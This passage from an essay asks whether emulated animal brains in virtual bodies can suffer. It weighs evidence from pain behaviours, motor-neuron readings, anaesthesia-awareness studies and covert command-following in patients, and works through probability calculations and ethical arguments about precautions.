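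If the group had trained the decoder on limping flies, the sphinx would probably have limped. Training the synapses as well would make the result even harder to interpret. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, for example, builds the fly's connectome into the controller, which then learns to move the body. If that fly learned to limp, it would be hard to tell how much of the limp came from the fly's wiring and how much from training. Mineault found a simpler version of the problem in the video of a fly brain playing a music game. The creator had trained the brain heavily on one song, and it made little use of its visual input.

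Muñoz Arias's approach avoids part of this problem because it uses no trained decoder between the motor neurons and the actuators. But it requires a model that includes the nerve cord, where most of a fly's motor neurons are.

### Reading a grimace from motor neurons

If the link or the body can't express a command, a researcher can look for the command in the emulated neurons. This is easiest for the face. The motor neurons for a rodent's facial muscles are in the facial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, so a whole-brain emulation of a mouse or rat should contain them. Most motor neurons for the limbs and trunk are in the spinal cord, which a brain-only emulation would leave out.

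According to *Circuits in the Ventral Medulla That Phase-Lock Motoneurons for Coordinated Sniffing*, motor neurons for different muscles form separate groups in the facial nucleus. For example, those for the muscles that push the whiskers forward are in the lower outer part, while those for some of the muscles that pull the whisker pad back are in the upper outer part. A modeller could therefore estimate which muscle a neuron controls from its position, even if the brain scan did not include the face.

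*Efficacy of LED Photobiomodulation for Functional and Axonal Regeneration* describes touching the surface of a mouse's eye with wet cotton wool. A normal mouse closes the eye, but a mouse with a cut in the relevant part of the facial nerve does not. Similarly, the brain of an emulated mouse without eyelids could send the signal to close the eye, but nothing would move.

To look for a grimace, a researcher would compare the activity of these groups of motor neurons before and after a simulated injury. The measurement should cover at least several seconds, so that a blink isn't mistaken for a grimace. The whisker and nose muscles also move in time with breathing and sniffing, so the researcher would need to compare periods with similar breathing.

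Recordings from live mice could be used to calibrate this measurement. *Mesotrode allows chronic simultaneous mesoscale cortical imaging* describes recording from the facial nucleus of mice and linking its activity to facial movements. If researchers also scored the mice's faces for pain, they could learn how much motor neuron activity corresponds to each score.

Attempts to lick could also be detected from neural activity, even though the virtual rodents have no tongue. The motor neurons for the tongue and jaw are also in the brainstem. *Constructing an adult orofacial premotor atlas in Allen mouse CCF* maps the neurons that drive them, including those for sticking out the tongue and closing the jaw. An emulated rat that brought its mouth to a sore paw while its tongue motor neurons fired rhythmically would be attempting to lick the paw.

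### Reading movements from a paralysed person's brain

Research on paralysis provides direct evidence that a brain can produce recognisable motor commands when the body doesn't move. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in three people with severe paralysis. The participants attempted or imagined more than 40 different movements, often without visibly moving. Software identified many of these movements from brain activity at rates well above chance. Two participants then used the system to control an avatar that spoke and gestured for them.

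Earlier work had shown the same for speech and facial expression. In 2009, *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* described a volunteer with near-total paralysis who produced vowels through a speech synthesiser by attempting to speak. Accuracy rose from 45 to 70 percent with practice. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes how researchers converted a later participant's brain signals into text, speech and an avatar's facial movements.

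These results are encouraging for emulation, but the method has two weaknesses. The first is that activity in the motor cortex doesn't prove that the brain has sent a command to the muscles. One of Brosler and colleagues' participants only imagined the gestures, and the software could still recognise them. Activity in facial motor neurons is better evidence because these neurons connect directly to the muscles.

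The other weakness is that software may fail in conditions it wasn't trained on. Brosler and colleagues' software, when trained only on gestures made alone, did worse on gestures that participants combined with speech. Software trained on healthy rats might similarly decode an injured rat's brain activity incorrectly. Researchers could ask the human participants to attempt a particular movement and use that movement as the training label, but for an emulated rat they would have to get labels from live rats or scripted movements.

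Limb movements are harder to recover from a brain-only emulation, because the spinal cord does more than pass on commands. It can withdraw a paw by itself, so the brain may contain no command for that movement. Brosler and colleagues also had more trouble telling leg movements apart, though probably because their electrodes covered the brain areas for the face and arm better than the area for the leg. Even if a fly model had no legs, a researcher could at least check the giant fibres in its brain for an attempted escape.

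Removing the body changes the brain's activity because the brain no longer gets feedback from movement. When a live rat lifts a sore paw, its brain receives signals that the pressure on the paw has stopped and that the leg is bent. An emulated brain without a body would receive neither signal, so it might keep sending the command to lift the paw long after a live rat's brain would have stopped. To avoid this, a modeller could calculate the movement each command would have caused and send the matching sensory signals back to the brain.

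## What the presence or absence of a pain behaviour shows

Suppose researchers simulate an injury to an emulated rat's paw, watch the animal for an hour, and see no limp, hunch or grimace. How strongly this suggests that the rat is not in pain depends on how often a rat with that body would show those signs if it were in pain, and how often it would show them if it felt no pain.

### How much a missing sign is worth

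A likelihood ratio combines those two frequencies. It is the probability of an observation if the animal is in pain, divided by the probability of the same observation if it is not. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of pain before the observation gives the odds afterwards:

*odds after = odds before × P(observation | pain) / P(observation | no pain)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a pain behaviour appears in 80 percent of animals in pain and 5 percent of others, and that researchers start with a 30 percent probability that the emulated rat is in pain. Nobody has measured these numbers for an emulation. If the virtual body can produce the behaviour but doesn't, that absence is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, times as likely if the rat is in pain as if it isn't. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, by 0.21 gives odds of 0.09, which is a probability of about 8 percent.

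Now suppose the body and the link let through only a share *t* of all such signs, whatever caused them. The ratio for absence becomes

(1 − 0.80*t*)/(1 − 0.05*t*)

| Share of signs let through | Ratio if the sign is absent | Probability of pain if the sign is absent | Probability of pain if the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 8% | 87% |
| Half | 0.62 | 21% | 87% |
| A quarter | 0.81 | 26% | 87% |
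| None | 1 | 30% | The sign cannot appear |

For the virtual rat's grimace, *t* is zero, so a calm face leaves the probability unchanged, however long the rat is watched. Repeating the simulation may not help with other signs either, because a simulation without random elements does the same thing every time it starts from the same state.

A sign that does appear is equally strong evidence in the first three rows, because blocking reduces its frequency with and without pain by the same factor. Real links might reduce the two frequencies unequally. For example, a controller trained on healthy rats could suppress most limps caused by pain but let ordinary stumbles through. If it let through a quarter of the limps caused by pain and all of the others, a visible limp would raise the probability of pain to 63 percent instead of 87.

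The 80 percent also depends on the type of pain. Mice with injured leg nerves didn't grimace in Langford and colleagues' tests, although they may have been in pain. If only 10 percent of animals with some kind of pain showed a sign, its absence would lower the probability of pain from 30 to 29 percent, even in a perfect body.

### A limp that comes from training

Engineered controllers can cause the opposite problem by adding signs of pain. Suppose a controller makes the rat limp in half of all runs, regardless of what the emulated nervous system commands, and follows those commands in the other half. With the same starting figures, the rat limps in 90 percent of runs with pain and 52.5 percent of runs without, so seeing a limp raises the probability of pain only to 42 percent. If the controller makes the rat limp in every run, a limp doesn't change the probability.

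In the half-and-half case, a missing limp still lowers the probability to 8 percent, because the limp can be missing only when the controller is passing on the nervous system's commands. A body that blocks signs of pain therefore mainly weakens the evidence from their absence, while a controller that produces signs on its own weakens the evidence from their presence.

Comparing injured and uninjured runs would show whether a controller always limps, but not whether engineers had trained it to limp whenever it receives an injury signal. Researchers would learn from such a trained limp only that the virtual rat had received the signal they sent. To learn anything about pain, they need a reason to think that a system that felt nothing would not have limped in the same way after receiving the same signal.

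### Paralysed animals and the law

Live animals can also be in pain without showing it. Muscle-blocking drugs stop nerves from making muscles contract, but they don't stop pain. A rat given only such a drug before surgery would lie still but might feel the whole operation.

Article 14 of Directive 2010/63, the European Union's law on animals in research, requires member states to ensure that nobody gives an animal a drug that hides its signs of pain unless the animal also receives enough anaesthetic or painkiller. Researchers who use such a drug must provide a scientific justification and details of the anaesthetic or painkiller.

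An emulated mouse brain in a body without a face, like the paralysed animal, could not grimace. The directive covers only live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it would not protect the emulation, just as it does not protect live flies and worms. It also requires researchers to replace live animals wherever another method is scientifically satisfactory. A good enough emulation would presumably count as a replacement, whether or not it could suffer.

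### Aware under anaesthesia

Human surgery provides better evidence, because patients can describe afterwards what they felt. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) summarises a British audit of patients who became aware when they were supposed to be unconscious. About 1 in 8,000 patients given a muscle blocker reported this, compared with about 1 in 136,000 patients not given one.

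One explanation is that an unparalysed patient who is too lightly anaesthetised moves, which prompts the anaesthetist to give more anaesthetic, while a paralysed patient cannot give that warning. Pandit thinks paralysis also makes the brain more aroused. When the brain sends a command to move, it expects sensations that confirm the movement, and their absence may wake it further. Patients in the audit found being unable to move more distressing than any pain, and only those who had received muscle blockers suffered psychological trauma.

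The audit chapter by Cook and Pandit gives an overall rate of awareness during general anaesthesia of about 1 in 20,000, and about 1 in 670 for caesarean sections, but these rates count only patients who remembered and reported being aware. Tests during surgery find many more patients who can respond. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the muscle blocker, so that the hand can still move, and then asks the patient to squeeze. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that 393 of 1,131 patients, about 35 percent, responded at some point, according to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*. *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, cites a rate of only 5 percent immediately after a breathing tube is inserted. Patients who respond usually remember little or nothing.

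Pandit points out that these patients rarely move the free hand until someone asks them to, even though they could use it to signal that they are awake. A virtual rat with a complete face might not use it to show pain either, so it would be a mistake to rely too much on a body being capable of pain behaviours.

Pain behaviours probably also occur without awareness. Lightly anaesthetised patients who have received no muscle blocker often jerk a limb or grimace during surgery. Pandit reports that none has been known to respond to a spoken command, and very few remember anything. Their lack of awareness is hard to confirm because they may have been aware and then forgotten.

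### Commands in the brain but not in the body

Some people with severe brain injuries can follow instructions in ways that only brain recordings detect. A doctor might ask a patient to imagine playing tennis while a scanner or scalp electrodes record the response. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 353 patients at six centres. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25 percent) responded in their brain activity.

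The same tests missed most patients known to understand. Of 112 who visibly followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38 percent) also showed brain activity indicating that they were following commands. The tasks require several minutes of sustained attention, which is harder than squeezing a hand once. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes a patient who failed such a test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

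Tests can also give false alarms. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published analyses on recordings from patients whom nobody had asked to do anything. Three of the ten falsely detected a response in 14 to 23 percent of patients. With one method, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14 percent after one run to 63 percent after seven. Correcting how another method estimated random variation reduced its false alarms from about 23 percent to less than 1 percent in a new group of patients.

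Researchers who look for hidden pain commands in an emulated brain could easily mistake a false alarm for a real command, because they can run the emulation as often as they like. If a detector gives a false alarm in 5 percent of independent runs, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 runs is 64 percent. Researchers should decide in advance how many runs to do, and test the detector on the uninjured emulation first.

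General measures of awareness can also fail when a subject is paralysed. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) analysed scalp recordings from six volunteers who were awake but completely paralysed. Most measures worked well before the paralysis but then classified the volunteers as unaware. The error rate ranged from 7 percent for the best measure to 100 percent for one based on the complexity of the signal. Many of the measures had apparently been picking up electrical activity from muscles.

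A simulated brain produces no such muscle activity unless a modeller adds it, so a measure developed on live animals' scalp recordings could classify an emulated brain as unaware for the same bad reason. Measures that use the activity of individual neurons would avoid this error.

### Should people presume that an emulation can suffer?

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, the principle is that people should start by assuming an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the animal it copies, and care for it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then deserve the same care as a live one, whether or not its virtual body had a face that could grimace.

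The best argument for the principle is that an emulation is supposed to copy the brain's causal structure. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's description of software with an "internal causal structure" essentially the same as the original brain's. If pain depends on that structure, a faithful copy should feel pain too. The possible errors also differ in severity. Giving a painkiller to a program that feels nothing wastes some effort, while withholding it from one that can suffer could cause great harm, possibly in thousands of copies.

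Hawkins makes a similar case for unresponsive patients, whose grimaces doctors often dismiss as reflexes. Hawkins argues that doctors should presume these patients are conscious and strongly consider pain relief, even after a negative brain test. However, painkillers can make a patient less alert and interfere with rehabilitation. Pain relief might similarly make an emulated animal less useful for research.

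The main objection to Sandberg's principle is that it depends heavily on what counts as an emulation. Eon Systems' fly, for example, largely lacks learning and internal states, so treating it exactly like a live fly would extend the analogy to features that nobody has copied. Strict rules could also discourage work that might eventually spare live animals. The principle seems most useful as a default that applies more strongly as the emulation improves. Because it is a rule about treatment, people can adopt it without believing that a particular emulation is in pain.

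### Is behaviour too easy to fake?

Others would treat a simulated animal's behaviour as weak evidence of pain. They can point to the fly body that walked convincingly under the control of a worm's nervous system. Training is good at reproducing whatever behaviour people reward, and the behaviour then stops being evidence about what produces it. With live rats, people have evidence besides the limp. Rats share ancestors, nociceptors and much of their brain anatomy with humans, who know from experience what a sore foot feels like.

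A limp that was rewarded in training is weak evidence of pain, because the reward could explain it. A limp would be stronger evidence in an emulation that copied a rat's wiring and was never rewarded for limping. If the limp stopped after a simulated painkiller and returned as the drug wore off, that would support the claim that the emulation had copied the rat's response to injury. The emulation might still feel nothing, but fakery would no longer be the obvious explanation for the limp.

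The argument also applies to behaviour that suggests an animal is not in pain, such as looking calm or walking with a healthy gait. An engineer can train a virtual animal to do these things as easily as to limp, so anyone who distrusts a trained limp should distrust them too.

### Does feeling require a body or living tissue?

Chomanski describes an objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of the brain. Neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and this conversion might be what produces feeling. If so, a program that copied only which neurons fire and when would leave out what produces feeling. Every known case of pain has occurred in living tissue, which supports this view, and nobody can yet say which properties of that tissue pain could occur without.

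In a well-known reply, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines taking a person with a headache and replacing their neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person would keep complaining of the headache throughout. If feeling required tissue, the headache would fade or vanish at some point while the person sincerely insisted that it still hurt, which Chalmers finds implausible. Someone who accepts Mandelbaum's objection can answer that this might happen despite being implausible, or that no artificial part could match a neuron so exactly.

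Behaviour can't settle this dispute, because a faithful emulation would limp whether or not it felt anything. Suppose an observer gives a 40 percent probability that software can feel pain, and a 75 percent probability that an injured emulation is in the state that would be pain in a live rat. Multiplying these gives a 30 percent probability of pain, as before. A limp raises the second probability to 98 percent but leaves the first unchanged, so the probability of pain rises only to 39 percent. Without a limp, it falls to 15 percent. The earlier figures of 87 and 8 percent apply only if limping is equally informative about both questions.

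In another version of the view, feeling requires a body, living or not. Pandit draws on the anatomist Ray Guillery, who argued that consciousness results from movement. In his account, lower parts of the nervous system start an action and send the cortex a copy of the command. The cortex compares this copy with the sensations that follow, and a mismatch arouses it. A brain with no body could not make this comparison because it would make no movements.

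Halder and colleagues' paralysed volunteers were awake when they couldn't move at all, which makes it hard to accept that consciousness requires continuous movement. An emulation copied from an adult rat would inherit connections that developed in a working body, so a defender of that view couldn't dismiss the volunteers just because they had spent their lives in working bodies. Guillery's account also suggests a reason for concern, because an emulated rat that kept trying to close its eyes and never felt them close could become more aroused by the mismatch.

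### Are today's emulations too crude?

Many people who accept that a future emulation might suffer would say that the question of whether current ones do doesn't yet arise. This is the most persuasive sceptical position about current systems. Eon's fly and OpenWorm's worm have fixed synapses and hardly any slow chemical signals, so neither has an obvious way to stay in an unpleasant state after an injury signal stops.

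Nobody knows the minimum a nervous system needs to feel pain, so nobody can tell how far below it these systems are. A crude copy of a brain might also go wrong in ways that a live brain doesn't. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that flawed early scans of human brains could produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". A similar flaw in a rat emulation could leave its pain circuits permanently active.

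Recording every neuron isn't enough to measure suffering without an agreed account of which activity amounts to suffering. Researchers can record nearly all the neurons in some small live animals, and they still disagree about whether those animals feel pain. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a short preprint, therefore overstates its case when it argues that Eon's fly has moved digital suffering from philosophy to "empirical measurement". It also describes the fly as running a complete connectome, but the model leaves out the nerve cord.

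### What researchers could do

Researchers don't have to settle these disputes before taking precautions. The table compares four options.

| Option | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add a face and trunk muscles | Extensive modelling and slower simulation | The link doesn't carry the commands, or the new parts cause distress |
| Read motor commands | Calibration with live animals | False alarms and missed commands |
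| Restrict harmful inputs | Loss of most pain research | Pain starts inside the nervous system |
| Combine measures | All of the costs above | The measures miss the same kinds of pain |

Adding movable parts is useful only if the emulated brain can control them. If the link between brain and body carried a quarter of grimace commands, a perfect new face would change the result for a missing grimace only from 30 to 26 percent. The engineer should check the link before spending months on cheeks and whiskers. Scripted commands can test whether the face works, including whether the eyelids close, without a brain attached, so the test doesn't require hurting an emulated animal.

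A more detailed body could also make an emulated animal's life worse. A soft belly with pressure sensors could signal cramp, and a badly tuned joint might activate nociceptors at every step. With today's sparse sensors, the virtual rat would feel neither. But a body that can carry out more of the brain's motor commands might spare the animal some of the distress that paralysed patients report. Modellers could add muscles first and pain sensors later, checking after each change whether an uninjured emulation behaves normally.

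Researchers who read motor commands directly can avoid most of the work of building a virtual face. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, a 2015 study, showed that software could detect attempted movements in awake, paralysed volunteers. Attempted movements should be easier to detect in an emulation, because researchers have access to each motor neuron. But calibrating this method would require some live animals to be in pain. Reading commands also doesn't help an animal that is distressed because its body doesn't respond.

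A body that seems to show no pain behaviour is worth examining more closely. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* reports that software found deliberate facial movements in patients who had seemed unresponsive. A virtual animal's attempt at a pain behaviour could similarly produce a movement too small for an observer to notice. The physics engine records every joint angle, so checking for such movements takes very little work.

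Restricting harmful inputs is the most direct way to reduce the risk. Most projects that use current virtual flies would lose almost nothing, since they have no use for a simulated burn. Researchers who study injury would lose much more, but they could adopt another of Sandberg's proposals, which Gizmodo describes, and give virtual painkillers to virtual mice. The painkiller would need to act on the signals that reach the brain. Weakening only the commands to the legs would also stop the limp, but any pain could remain, as it can when an animal is given a muscle blocker without an anaesthetic.

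Even blocking every nociceptor might not prevent pain. When Jones, Foster and colleagues activated neurons in the amygdala of mice, the mice began guarding an uninjured paw. Many people who lose a limb feel pain where it used to be, although the limb can no longer send signals. An emulated brain that receives no input from most of its body might be in a similar condition.

Combining measures helps when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a reading of the facial motor neurons detects pain in 60 percent of animals that have it and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of those that don't. For a virtual rat without a face, a negative reading would lower the probability of pain from 30 to 16 percent. If the rat also had a body and link that could show a limp, and it didn't limp, the probability would fall to about 4 percent. This assumes the two measures are independent. The real probability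 would be higher if some kind of pain produced neither a limp nor a grimace command.

Researchers running a future rodent emulation could sensibly start with the uninjured animal, record its motor neurons and joint angles, and keep harmful inputs off unless an experiment needs them. For such an experiment, they could set a limit in advance and have the software pause the simulation when the measures cross it. No laboratory can stop a live animal's pain that quickly. The researchers could also restore a copy saved before the injury, although that would not undo any pain the emulation had already felt.
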